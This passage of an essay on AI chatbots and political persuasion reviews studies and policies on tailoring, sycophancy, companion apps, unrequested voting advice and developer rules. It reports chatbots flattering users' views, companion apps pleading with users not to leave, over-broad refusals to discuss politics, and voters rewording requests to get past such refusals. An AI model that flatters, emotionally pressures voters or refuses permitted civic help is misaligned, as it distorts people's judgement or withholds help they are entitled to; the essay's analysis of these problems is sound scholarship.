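### What a small average leaves open

An average gain of 0.43 points from tailoring is good news for anyone worried that tailored propaganda will swing elections, but it is weaker evidence about the effect on individuals. The average would be the same if tailoring moved one listener in fifty by 21.5 points and had no effect on the others. The large experiments also mostly gave the models people's demographics, politics and stated reasons, which is different from having them look for the moment when a particular person is lonely or tired.

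How much tailoring changes people's minds also doesn't settle whether it wrongs them. Suppose a chatbot learns that a voter was recently widowed and suggests that her late husband would have been disappointed by a no vote. Even if she votes no anyway, the chatbot has tried to use her grief to bypass her judgement. This is a process harm, meaning a harm in how it tried to influence her.

### Agreement that carries no information

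Flattery is an odd case for a theory of persuasion because the listener ends up holding the view they started with. Researchers call it sycophancy, which *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) defines as a model's tendency to align with a user's stated or implied views instead of giving a neutral or objective one. Agreeing with someone who is right doesn't count, provided the chatbot would have given the same assessment to someone who thought the opposite. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) gives an example of a chatbot failing that condition. If a user asks whether films are getting longer or it's just them, the chatbot will probably agree that films are getting longer, but it will probably also agree that they are getting shorter if the user asks that instead.

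Chatbots also adapt to users' political views. For *AI Pandering* (2026), researchers had language models pose as users with different politics and talk to ChatGPT and Grok about immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety. Although the simulated users never stated their ideology, the chatbots expressed different levels of confidence in identical facts and moved towards the user's initial view in 60% to 90% of conversations. MIT's *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable* describes a study of two weeks of people's real conversations, which found that these features often make models more agreeable over long conversations. A chatbot that remembers a voter may therefore be less likely to challenge that voter's opinions.

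*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments, with 3,285 participants, on how sycophantic chatbots affect people's views. Hedrih's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (2026) describes the first experiment, in which 1,083 Americans talked to GPT-4o. The chatbot had instructions to affirm one group's views on gun control and to challenge another's. A third group's chatbot had no special instructions, and a control group chatted about cats and dogs.

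*What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that an affirming chatbot made participants' attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme and increased their certainty by 4.04 points. A challenging chatbot made attitudes 2.28 points less extreme, and one without instructions had no significant effect on extremity. When the third experiment separated facts from validation, one-sided facts drove the increase in extremity, while validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. Participants tended to see the affirming chatbots as unbiased and the challenging ones as highly biased.

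*AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants saw information biased for or against ranked-choice voting, written in either a neutral or a very flattering tone. The biased information had a strong effect on their attitudes, and flattery had a smaller, separate effect. Both effects were weaker among people who already knew something about ranked-choice voting.

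The strongest evidence on the other side comes from *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), in which 1,500 people made decisions across 30 tasks, from investing to supporting public policies. Before each decision, participants said which way they leaned, and some then talked to a chatbot. The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, offering 63% more arguments for a person's leaning than against it. Yet compared with no conversation, it brought the choices of people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together. Most of this effect disappeared when the chatbot was instructed to be more sycophantic, but even then it didn't significantly push people further apart.

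Conlon and Schwardmann explain the benefit by saying that the chatbot's useful information outweighed its bias. This fits the *Financial Times* data editor's argument that AI tends to move people towards mainstream and expert opinion (mentioned in Semafor's *AI flattery makes you meaner, study finds*, 2026). But being better than no conversation is a low standard. Since extra sycophancy weakened the benefit, a less sycophantic chatbot might have helped people more.

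### Why a listener could object to being agreed with

Suppose a voter is 60% confident that ranked-choice voting would be fairer and asks an adviser. An independent adviser would agree 80% of the time if the voter is right and 30% of the time if the voter is wrong, so agreement should raise the voter's confidence to 80%. A flatterer agrees equally often either way, so the voter's confidence should stay at 60% however many times it agrees. A voter who mistakes the flatterer for an independent adviser will instead become 80% confident after one conversation, and about 97% confident after three if they treat each as a separate opinion.

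United Nations University's *The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket* describes a model in which even a perfectly rational reasoner can spiral into false confidence by talking to a sycophantic AI.

The voter still holds the same opinion but no longer has an accurate sense of how well supported it is. A voter who is 97% confident is probably less likely to read the opponents' leaflet than one who is 60% confident. Shiffrin's theory explains the objection well, because the extra confidence comes from the chatbot's wish-fulfilling answers, not from the merits of the measure.

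Agreement can also affect how people see their opponents. Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, had 1,983 American Democrats and Republicans talk to chatbots that took on a party identity. When a chatbot that shared their party disagreed with them, the gap in their warmth towards the two parties was about 3 points smaller afterwards than when it agreed, though their positions hardly changed. The effect had faded a month later, and people found conversations that defied their expectations less satisfying.

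The means-based limit here is that a chatbot's assessment of a fact or an argument shouldn't depend on which answer the user would like. The chatbot can still be polite and choose examples that suit the person. Nor should it be required to argue with everybody, because disagreeing by rule would ignore reasons, just as flattery does.

### Companions

Some chatbots offer friendship or romance, often over months. Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) found, in five studies with 3,075 participants, that sycophantic AI immediately provides the kind of emotional support people usually associate with close friends and family. In one of the studies, users became more willing to seek its advice over three weeks. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. These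 studies concern personal life, so any political effect is an inference, though a plausible one.

A lonely person has reason to feel grateful to an AI companion after three weeks of kindness, but that kindness isn't evidence that the companion understands voting systems. El-Sayed and colleagues warn that long interactions also allow persuasion in steps too small to notice. In an experiment by Velez and colleagues, eight weeks of covert argument barely changed participants' opinions, but they were using a general chatbot, not confiding in a companion.

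A companion can also apply emotional pressure that a stranger can't. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas et al., 2025) examines what companion apps do when users try to say goodbye. One of its experiments used messages such as "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" A companion could easily adapt such messages to an election. If it told the voter that it would feel closer to someone who voted yes, it would be falsely presenting its affection as a reason to support the measure.

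Few people object when friends influence each other's politics. But a friend usually has a life and opinions of their own, and can be persuaded in turn. Overnight, a company can change the political views that all its AI companions express, while each user still feels they are hearing from the same friend.

In *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism*, Bye and Kuhlmann (2026) accept that companies can exploit people by simulating affection, but object that regulators and developers now presume that anyone attached to an AI is confused. Many users know what they are talking to. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o in 2026, which affected an estimated 800,000 users, many people's protests were taken as evidence of their dependence. Users cannot defend a relationship if calling it valuable is taken as proof that they need protection from it.

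Bye and Kuhlmann criticise laws in California and New York on these grounds. They also report that major platforms responded to China's 2026 rules against engineering emotional dependence by removing companion features altogether. They argue that without an AI to talk to, some users would talk to no one.

This objection is strong because ascriptive autonomy includes choosing whom to think with, even if others consider the choice sad or foolish. It is a good reason not to remove AI companions, or forbid them to discuss politics with someone who has nobody else to ask about the ballot. It is a much weaker reason to let a companion plead or make its affection depend on the user's vote. Bye and Kuhlmann themselves distinguish warnings about how a system behaves from rules that override how people understand their own experience. A limit on pleading restricts the system's behavior and leaves users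 free to be as attached to it as they like.

The same reasoning applies to users who want flattery. Someone nervous about speaking for the measure at a council meeting may ask their AI companion to say only encouraging things. The companion can do so, because the user knows the praise isn't an honest assessment. If the user later asks whether their argument about turnout is any good, they are asking for an honest assessment, and the companion should tell them if it isn't.

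## Unrequested opinions and one system advising millions

A chatbot might argue openly, and with good reasons, that a city should adopt ranked-choice voting. If it has no hidden sponsor, its claims are accurate and few enough to follow, and it doesn't frighten or flatter anyone, it would be hard to call this manipulation. A voter could still complain that they never asked for the chatbot's opinion, or that most of their neighbours are getting the same opinion from the same source.

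### What the voter asked for

If a voter asks for the best case for a ballot measure, the answer can be as one-sided as a lawyer's closing speech, because the voter knows it is one-sided and can ask for the other case next. The answer still should not include invented figures, because the voter agreed only to hear persuasion.

A voter who asks "How should I vote on this?" has invited a recommendation, but it's less clear what the recommendation should be based on. Someone who cares most about the winner having broad support has a reason to vote yes, while someone who cares most about a simple ballot has a reason to vote no. If the chatbot answers "Vote yes" without knowing which matters more to the voter, it also chooses the voter's priorities for them.

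A voter may ask a chatbot only how officials would count the ballots. If the chatbot explains the count and then recommends a yes vote, the voter hasn't agreed to hear that recommendation.

Before the 2026 midterms, reporters found people asking chatbots how to vote. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *‘Who should I vote for?’* (2026) describes Mia Taylor of Los Angeles, who photographed her ballot and asked Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, whom to vote for. Claude declined to say. Taylor, a liberal Democrat, next asked for links to progressive groups and for strategic options, because she wanted to help stop Spencer Pratt, a Republican running for mayor. Claude then advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, over Nithya Raman, a council member. In Atlanta, Chris Johnson asked ChatGPT which candidate was the most libertarian and got no direct answer until he told it to go by voting records.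 Rand, who studies AI persuasion, gave a chatbot an hour-long video of a school board forum and asked which candidates best matched his values.

These people supplied the aims, and the chatbots worked out which vote would serve them. Such conditional advice takes a person's priorities as given, so it raises less of a consent problem than a flat recommendation. It can still be wrong, and a voter who is given a recommendation without the reasons has little chance to spot a factual mistake behind it. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports a study in which Forum AI asked four leading chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error.

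### Choosing what to hear

The legal scholar James Grimmelmann has built a theory of free speech around consent to listen. *Listeners' Choices* (Grimmelmann 2019) treats speech as a matching problem, in which speakers choose listeners and listeners choose speakers. When their choices conflict, he thinks listeners' choices should usually prevail, because people's attention is scarcer than their capacity to speak.

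Whether unwilling listeners can stop a message depends on how many people it reaches. *Listeners' Choices Online* (Grimmelmann, 2025) discusses a man whose jacket bore an obscene slogan against the military draft. Both willing and unwilling people saw it, and the unwilling ones had to look away because banning the jacket would have kept the message from everyone else. That reason doesn't apply when a speaker addresses one person. A homeowner can send a campaigner away without stopping the campaigner from trying next door. Undecided listeners can't tell whether they want to hear something until somebody offers, so courts often give the speaker a first chance to ask.

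Grimmelmann writes about services that carry other people's speech, but the argument seems to extend naturally to a chatbot's own answers. A chatbot writes each answer for one person, so leaving out a recommendation takes nothing from anybody else. Asking whether the person wants one also takes little effort, and Grimmelmann observes that the law, very roughly, expects whoever can resolve such a conflict most easily to do so. A chatbot that has explained the count can add one line offering to say which way the arguments seem to point, and the voter can ignore it.

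There is little American law on a right not to listen. Bhagwat (2025), in *Respecting Listeners' Autonomy*, starts from the right not to speak, which the Supreme Court recognised in 1943 when it held that schools couldn't make Jehovah's Witness children salute the flag. He argues that people must have a matching but limited right against a state that forces its messages on them. He thinks they have only an interest against private speakers, which the state may consider when it settles a dispute between speaker and listener. So a voter who gets an unwanted recommendation from a chatbot has probably suffered no legal wrong, but may still have reason to wish it had just answered the question.

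Consent can't be all that matters, though. Alan Chen (2025), in *Pluralism and Listeners’ Choices Online*, objects that speakers often want to reach precisely the people who haven't asked to hear them, and that persuasion is hard to imagine if everybody hears only what they choose. He describes a hypothetical social media platform that flags doubtful claims and, after a user has read ten stories in a row from one political side, shows one from the other. Users can't switch this off, but the platform tells them about it when they join. Chen worries that Grimmelmann's theory might let lawmakers forbid such a platform for being disloyal to its users' choices, and he thinks such a ban would make public debate worse.

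A chatbot that supplies only what people request may leave their mistakes uncorrected. If a voter asking about a ranked-choice voting measure wrongly assumes that the city's machines can't count ranked ballots, the chatbot should correct the mistake unasked. If the voter asks for the supporters' case, it can mention that opponents have one too. These additions give the voter more to think about, whereas an unrequested recommendation adds only the fact that the chatbot favours a yes vote. That might be useful evidence if the chatbot had a good record on such questions, but someone who asks for the facts hasn't indicated that they want help weighing them.

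A single unrequested opinion from an AI system is a minor offence, about as bad as a librarian handing over a book on voting systems and telling the borrower which way to vote. But a librarian speaks to perhaps a few dozen people a day, not millions, and the librarian in the next town may well disagree.

### One adviser for a whole city

Suppose 100,000 people vote on the measure and 8% of them, the share Pew found for the midterms, consult chatbots. Suppose one in ten of those 8,000, or 800 people, simply vote as advised. Suppose also that one way of voting would serve these 800 people's aims better, and that any adviser has a 30% chance of recommending the worse one.

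Suppose 800 voters in a city each follow an adviser that has a 70% chance of recommending the better of two options. If they have separate advisers whose mistakes are unrelated, about 560 will vote for the better option and 240 for the worse, a net gain of about 320 votes. If they all rely on one system that gives everyone the same answer, there is a 70% chance that all 800 vote for the better option and a 30% chance that they all vote for the worse. The average gain is the same. But if the rest of the city prefers the better option by 500 votes, it will almost certainly still win with separate advisers, while with the single system it has a 30% chance of losing.

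The single system doesn't give any voter worse advice, since each has a 30% risk of bad advice either way. But the city loses the protection that comes from voters making different mistakes.

Individual voters do lose something when they try to learn from one another, because they usually can't tell whether people who agree reached their views separately or are repeating one chatbot. Suppose three neighbours agree with the voter who is 60% confident that the measure would be fairer, and each is as reliable as the independent adviser in the flattery example. If they reached their views separately, the voter should now be about 97% confident. If all three are repeating what one chatbot told them, their agreement counts as one opinion, and the voter should be 80% confident.

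None of this justifies limiting how many people a chatbot convinces. If its explanation of vote-splitting persuades half the city, thousands of people have had the chance to find a flaw in it, and some of them would probably have pointed it out. The problem is recommendations that people follow without examining the reasons for them.

### How alike the answers are

A system with a political slant can change people's political views. Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, report that in the US election experiment by Lin, Rand and others, likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points towards Kamala Harris after about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured her. In the experiment on ranked-choice voting, biased information strongly affected people's attitudes to that voting method. But researchers built in the slant in both cases, so the results don't show how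 slanted popular systems are.

Companies that make popular chatbots say they aim for neutrality, but tests suggest their chatbots aren't neutral. *Chatbots show political bias and steer voters toward some parties, analysis finds* reports that ChatGPT, Gemini and others tend to favour certain parties when people ask whom to vote for. Digital Trends describes a test in which Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, gave more right-leaning responses than other chatbots but still presented left-leaning arguments more often than right-leaning ones. Even Arya, which the social network Gab markets around Christian and conservative values, frequently gave left-leaning answers. If this is typical, a voter who consults three rival chatbots may hear less variety than they would expect from three different companies.

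Chatbots don't give everybody the same answer. Hsu, in *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User*, reports that MIT researchers are studying this variation. One of them, Adam Berinsky, warns voters against treating AI as a neutral source, though the team thinks it is too early for definite conclusions about systematic bias. Answers also change over time. Kulp (2025) reports that an MIT team asked a dozen models 12,000 election questions almost daily during the 2024 campaign and found that the traits the models associated with each candidate shifted.

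This variety makes it less likely that a whole city will get one recommendation, but some of it is undesirable. Rand says in the New York Times article reprinted by The Philadelphia Inquirer that AI tends to mirror users' biases. Rafael Batista, who studies sycophancy, told NPR that a chatbot might select whatever reinforces a voter's existing leanings, so that "you leave more confident, without necessarily learning more about the world." Free speech is supposed to expose people to views they don't hold, and voters who hear their own opinions repeated get little of that exposure.

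Even when voters get different recommendations, those recommendations may also rest on the same incomplete facts. The political scientist Yamil Velez thinks current chatbots probably favour candidates who are more vocal in the local press and on social media, because their positions are easier to find. Campaign strategists have noticed this, and some now publish material in formats that chatbots seem more likely to use, such as bullet points. Less vocal candidates could therefore lose out among both conservative and liberal voters.

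Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* that part of the problem is chatbot design, which presents one voice and one finished answer. They propose showing several personas side by side, each with a different perspective. On the ballot measure, a voter might see answers from a supporter, an opponent and an election official. The voter would see where they disagree and have to compare their views. But the personas would typically run on the same model, so all three could repeat the same mistake about turnout and appear to confirm it. Ghosh and colleagues reviewed existing research but didn't test the design, and they call for studies with real users.

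### The case against holding back

Keeping a chatbot out of politics altogether, as a cautious developer might, would be a serious mistake for reasons rooted in listener autonomy.

Refusing to discuss a contested topic keeps arguments from people who want them. This is one drawback of the broad restrictions that Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama, of the think tank The Future of Free Speech, found in companies' policies for generative AI. The loss is greatest where voters have few other sources. California's November ballot had 14 propositions, according to Marketplace's *Using generative AI for election-related research* (2026). Robert Siebelink, a Californian who turned to Claude, faced 61 candidates for governor in the primary. Velez doesn't dismiss such uses, because most people won't spend hours in the county clerk's office, and a chatbot's imperfect help may be better than what they would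 otherwise rely on.

Withholding an opinion can also insult the listener. Galley (2026), in *The Ethics of Persuasion*, imagines David, a professor on his way to lecture on vaccine misinformation. In a diner he meets Rebecca, a pregnant waitress who plans to refuse all vaccines for her child because she thinks the government has falsified the science. David has the evidence ready but says nothing because he has decided that she is incapable of weighing it. Galley argues that his silence is paternalistic because it substitutes his low estimate of her reasoning for her own judgement and treats her as someone to manage instead of someone to talk to. Galley holds that people have an obligation not to give up on persuading others for this reason, though other considerations can outweigh it.

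A developer behaves like David if it withholds the case for ranked-choice voting because it thinks voters would accept the argument uncritically. But Galley's argument concerns the motive for staying silent, and a developer can have other motives. It can check its motive by asking whether its reason would still apply if every user were a professor of political science. The belief that ordinary people can't cope with an argument would not apply, but the developer could still worry that one system's mistakes would affect a whole city, or think the system should answer the question people asked.

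A developer might have its chatbot withhold recommendations so that voters learn to think for themselves. This motive sounds kinder but is harder to defend. Galley draws on an example from Shiffrin, in which a woman refuses to help a man with his carpentry because she thinks he relies on others too much. Shiffrin considers refusing without explanation paternalistic, even though the woman does nothing to him. It would be different if she explained her reasons and persuaded him to try it alone. A chatbot could likewise suggest that the voter start by listing what matters to them, and go on helping if the voter would rather not.

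Refusals can also be pointless. Taylor and Johnson both met resistance at first, then got a recommendation by rewording the request. A rule this easy to get around offers little protection, and it mainly disadvantages people who don't know how to reword their requests.

The argument for persuading people has limits. Galley distinguishes inviting someone to consider reasons from doing so with an "authoritative air", which leaves the other person no room to argue back. A chatbot will keep replying to objections, but in Tomaino's studies, people who knew they were talking to a chatbot argued back less, partly because they thought its position was fixed. A chatbot that gives an opinion should therefore invite objections and change its assessment when somebody makes a good one.

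### Three policies for the ballot measure

A developer could have its chatbot stay neutral, argue any side on request, or give a reasoned view when asked.

Under the neutral policy, the chatbot explains the count and both sides' arguments but won't say how to vote. Anthropic similarly says that answers should help people "reach their own conclusions". There is some evidence that a neutral guide can do good. *A nonpartisan source-grounded AI voter guide is perceived as trustworthy* (2026) reports an experiment with 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas during the 2024 election. Those who used the guide rated its information as trustworthy and unbiased, and reported stronger intentions to vote and warmer feelings towards the other party's supporters. The experiment doesn't show that a guide with opinions would have done worse. Complete neutrality is impossible, because somebody has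 to decide which arguments to include. Neutrality also shouldn't extend to plain facts. If the machines can count ranked ballots, the chatbot should say so, whichever side that helps.

A chatbot that argues any side on request lets voters hear each case at full strength, as they might at a debate, and they know that the argument is one-sided. But many people will ask only for the side they already favour, so the chatbot should at least offer to argue the other.

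Giving a reasoned view answers the question that people like Taylor ask. The chatbot might say that the measure is better for someone who wants winners to have broad support, and the current system is better for someone who cares most about a simple ballot. If the voter has explained their priorities and still wants an overall judgement, the chatbot could give one, with its reasons, its confidence and the best argument against it. This treats the voter as an adult, but it carries the greatest risk of one mistake spreading through the city.

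The listener theories support different policies. Scanlon's 1972 theory and Strauss's persuasion principle are about what governments may suppress, and they give no ground for objecting to any of the three, because none withholds an argument from voters to stop them believing it. Both would count against a chatbot that weakened the opponents' case for fear that voters would accept it. Dworkin's concern about insult supports giving a view when asked, at least if the only reason for refusing is doubt about the voter's competence. Godfrey-Smith would allow even an honest opinion that nobody requested, because on his account politely telling people they are making a mistake doesn't interfere with them.

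Raz's emphasis on hearing many views favours a chatbot that will argue any side. Mill's does too, up to a point, but he also wanted people to hear opinions from those who actually hold them. Such a chatbot is a poor substitute for someone who believes what they are arguing, such as a neighbour who has spent months campaigning against a local measure.

Shiffrin's theory favours a chatbot that explains over one that decides, because a voter who asks for a recommendation in every race, year after year, and follows it without looking at the reasons is no longer forming political beliefs by responding to reasons. But her account of paternalism also counts against a flat refusal to help. Conditional advice satisfies both concerns fairly well, since the voter has to say what matters to them and can see how the recommendation follows.

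Scanlon's later theory gives the most weight to scale, because it takes into account everyone whom speech affects and what people with power over speech are likely to do. On this theory, the best policy can therefore depend on a chatbot's reach. A small civic group could reasonably let a chatbot with a few hundred users say which way it leans when asked. A company whose chatbot advises half the city has good reason to limit it to conditional advice, provided the chatbot still gives every argument the voter wants to hear.

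## Writing the limits down

A developer can use a written limit on persuasion to train a model, to tell customers how they may use it, or both. A legislature can write a similar limit for courts to apply. These uses call for different wording. A judge who may impose a fine needs a test the company could have applied in advance, whereas a developer can train a model on a broad principle and many examples.

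### How a text shapes a model

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour that the AI company Anthropic intends its chatbot Claude to have. Anthropic uses the text in training and treats it as the final authority on what Claude should be like, but concedes that Claude may not always live up to it.

Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, tested one way of turning a written constitution into training data. They gave a language model a constitution of their own and had it write short first-person reflections on about 10% of the documents in a training set, some 51 million in all. Each reflection considered the text so far in light of the constitution and cited any articles that seemed relevant. They then trained small models on the documents and reflections together, and afterwards on conversations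 written under the same constitution. Models trained on the reflections from the start followed the constitution better than models that received them only near the end. The benefit shrank when the later conversations didn't match the character the reflections had established.

With this method, the model writing the reflections interprets a vague clause separately in each of millions of documents. If a clause against "pressure" doesn't make clear whether a chatbot may remind a voter of a deadline, the model may allow the reminder in one document and forbid it in the next.

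Examples can help if they are hard enough. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many new examples in OpenAI's equivalent document have overdetermined answers, so they don't teach anyone what to do in difficult cases. An example in which a chatbot refuses to invent election results would have this fault. An example in which it gives a voter a true but alarming figure about rejected ballots would be more useful.

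### What developers ask of their models

Anthropic's concept of honesty includes being truthful, calibrated, non-deceptive and non-manipulative, as Mowshowitz notes in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*. Claude may change people's minds with evidence, arguments and emotional appeals that are accurate and relevant. It may not use techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses or biases, even if no one is harmed. Anthropic also wants Claude to protect people's ability to reason their way to their own conclusions, for example by offering balanced perspectives and being wary of promoting its own views. On contested political questions, Claude is meant not to volunteer opinions by default, a norm that an article in Lawfare describes as professional reticence.

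These principles come close to what a listener theory would recommend, but they are Anthropic's standard only for its general-access models, and some of its specialised models don't fully fit them. Manipulation is also not one of the "hard constraints", the few things that Claude must never do under any circumstances. *Two Surprising Things About Claude's Constitution* lists these constraints, such as those on weapons of mass destruction and attacks on critical infrastructure.

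The honesty principles apply only to Claude's sincere assertions, so it can write a one-sided essay for a student who asks for one. A campaign's chatbot is harder to classify because the campaign knows that it is performing a role, but the voter may take every sentence as a sincere answer. If honesty is for the listener's sake, whether the chatbot's statements count as sincere assertions should depend on what the voter understands.

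OpenAI's main limit applies to how people use its models. In its *Model Spec* (2025), the company promises not to let anyone use them for "targeted or scaled" manipulation, for undermining human autonomy or for eroding participation in civic processes. Mowshowitz reports that the October 2026 revision left these commitments unchanged. They clearly cover a campaign that deliberately manipulates thousands of voters, but it's less clear that they cover a chatbot that shames one voter without being told to, unless "scaled" includes the ordinary reach of a popular product.

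The revision also added a general aim that applies to such a case. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* names human agency as one of five core values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes this as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. That aim serves descriptive autonomy. Mowshowitz quotes a passage that protects ascriptive autonomy by warning that a model which privately decides what someone "really" wants substitutes its own judgement for theirs. The model may raise overlooked consequences and help the person reflect, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what they will decide as a decision they have already made.

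### Rules for customers

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to anyone who submits inputs to its models, including people who use the app and companies that build their own products. It forbids products that use "subliminal, manipulative, or deceptive techniques to distort behavior by impairing decision-making", whether or not the distortion does further harm.

Anthropic's rules on politics have shifted from restricting subjects towards restricting methods. An earlier policy forbade customers to promote any political candidate, party, issue or position. In 2025 Anthropic replaced it with narrower limits on deception, disruption and voter targeting, after users complained that the blanket rule had hampered policy research, civic education and political writing. A listener theory supports the change, because the old rule restricted a careful argument for ranked-choice voting as much as a dishonest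 one. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 still prohibited all political campaigning and lobbying, whatever the method.

The newest change is harder to judge. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* that on 12 November 2026 Anthropic dropped its ban on "personalized vote or campaign targeting based on individual profiles or data". The ban covered both a campaign that told a voter with poor eyesight about enlarged ballots and one that played on the voter's fear of making mistakes. The general clause on manipulative techniques may still cover the second campaign, but only if someone can show that it impaired the voter's decision-making, whereas the old rule required only evidence of a profile.

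Other limits in the policy depend on concealment. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) explains that the company combined its rules on fake accounts and hidden sponsors into one section, which applies to commercial as well as political deception. Customers may not intentionally conceal who sponsors a message meant to influence public opinion, and consumer chatbots must disclose that they are AI. But a campaign could put its name at the top of the page and still hide its chatbot's aim by presenting it as a neutral guide. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) uses a broader definition, in which covert influence operations are deceptive attempts to sway opinion or political outcomes without revealing the actors' true identity "or intentions".

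Rules for customers cover only a small part of political persuasion. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports an analysis of 250,000 conversations from one week. About 5.75% of US conversations touched on politics, public policy or social issues, while about 0.002% involved requests that broke the election rules. Whether Claude flatters or pressures people in the other political conversations depends mostly on how Anthropic has trained it.

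Anthropic may also agree to different restrictions with some government customers if it judges the safeguards adequate. The exception may have good uses, but free speech theories were designed mainly to restrain governments. They don't justify giving a government more freedom to manipulate citizens than a campaign has.

### Limits that depend on harm

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, the company's plan for managing severe risks from its most advanced models, has included harmful manipulation since September 2025. Google must consider further precautions when a model becomes capable enough that people could misuse it to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes settings, in ways likely to cause severe harm on a large scale. This is a reasonable way to decide when a model is too dangerous to release without safeguards, but it binds only Google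 and has little bearing on a chatbot that invents one turnout figure.

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act is binding law, and covers companies that supply AI systems as well as those that use them. El-Sayed and colleagues quote a 2023 draft whose structure survives in the final text. The ban applies when:

- a system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques;
- the aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision;
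- this causes them to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken;
- and the result is, or is likely to be, significant harm to them or to somebody else.

The article separately bans exploiting vulnerabilities such as age or disability, and this ban also requires significant harm. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on the prohibited practices count physical, psychological, financial and economic harm, and exclude lawful persuasion from the ban.

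A voter might vote for the ranked-choice measure only because a campaign's chatbot made up a rise in turnout. The technique would be deceptive, it would impair the voter's ability to make an informed decision, and it would change the vote. Significant harm is harder to show. A vote cast on a false belief costs the voter no money and probably causes no distress. One vote hardly ever changes a result, and if the measure passes, the city may be no worse governed.

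If a regulator added up the effects on thousands of voters and treated the referendum result as the harm, it would have to decide that adopting ranked-choice voting harms people, which is the question the voters were supposed to settle. The harm test was meant to confine the ban to serious cases, but in politics it either leaves manipulation unregulated or leads officials to judge which side deserved to win. The clearest exceptions are lies that do damage whatever one thinks of the measure, such as a false story that leads someone to attack a poll worker.

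A listener theory can identify the wrong without judging the measure. The voter had authority to weigh the evidence on turnout, and the campaign corrupted that evidence. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) likewise hold that manipulation always involves process harm, whether or not it succeeds. They point out that a developer can observe a model's behaviour before release, but not its effects. They also suggest that small harms to individuals may add up to a large harm to society.

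This doesn't mean the EU should delete the words "significant harm" from Article 5. Breaches carry fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Without the harm condition, a government could use that power to investigate a chatbot for arguing too emotionally on behalf of the government's critics. Scanlon's father's question about who would decide applies here. The wrong is real even without further harm, which settles what a developer should train its system to avoid, but not how much of it officials should police. Any broader law would be safer if it covered narrow, checkable acts, such as hiding a sponsor or fabricating a source.

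### A limit on viewpoint

Briefly's *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views* describes a July 2025 US executive order that focuses on the content of AI systems' answers. The order bars "woke" AI from federal contracts and requires systems the government buys to show "ideological neutrality" and "truth seeking". It gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of the dogma to be avoided. It binds federal agencies and, through their contracts, the companies that sell to them.

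A government has some freedom to choose its own tools. A city clerk who buys a chatbot to explain ballot measures should insist that it not take sides, and this requirement doesn't deprive voters of access to any argument. Listeners' interest in information also supports asking that the chatbot's answers be truthful.

The objection is that companies tend to sell versions of the same model to everyone. If a developer retrains its model to keep a federal contract, the government's dislike of a viewpoint can change what private citizens hear. Under both Scanlon's 1972 theory and Strauss's persuasion principle, it is wrong for officials to act on that dislike to stop people from being convinced, and Dworkin would consider it insulting. A purchasing condition is milder than a ban, but it can still put pressure on developers because the federal government is a very large customer.

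A viewpoint test also gives poor results, because a chatbot that openly gave sound reasons for a diversity programme might fail it, while one that shamed the programme's supporters and opponents equally might pass. The part of the order most compatible with a listener theory is its exception for ideological judgements that the user has prompted or can readily see, because that exception depends on what the listener knows.

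### Choosing the form of a limit

Lawyers distinguish rules, which specify conduct in advance, from standards, which state an aim and leave its application to judgement. "Do not invent evidence" is a rule, and "do not exploit people's weaknesses" is a standard. Askell and colleagues mostly prefer judgement. They accept that rules are more predictable, make violations easier to identify and make a model harder to manipulate. But rules fail in situations their writers didn't foresee, and a narrow rule can have broad effects on a model's character. A model taught always to recommend professional help, even when that doesn't serve the person, might learn that it cares more about covering itself than about the person's needs. A rule against ever giving a view on a ballot measure could teach a similar lesson.

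The Lawfare article objects that the constitution names competing values and in effect tells Claude to "weigh these, good luck". It also observes that the constitution's emphasis on the autonomous individual reflects a Western, liberal outlook. That is a fair point about the document as a whole, but people who value loyalty or tradition above independence can also resent being lied to before a vote.

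The choice between a rule and a standard can differ from one limit to another. A ban on fabricated evidence suits a rule, because there is hardly ever a good reason to fabricate evidence and others can check for it. A limit on appeals to shame suits a standard with examples, because shame sometimes fits the facts. A limit on hidden aims also suits a rule. Askell and colleagues favour firm commitments where people would otherwise have an incentive to manipulate the model, and every campaign has an incentive to argue that its own case is an exception.

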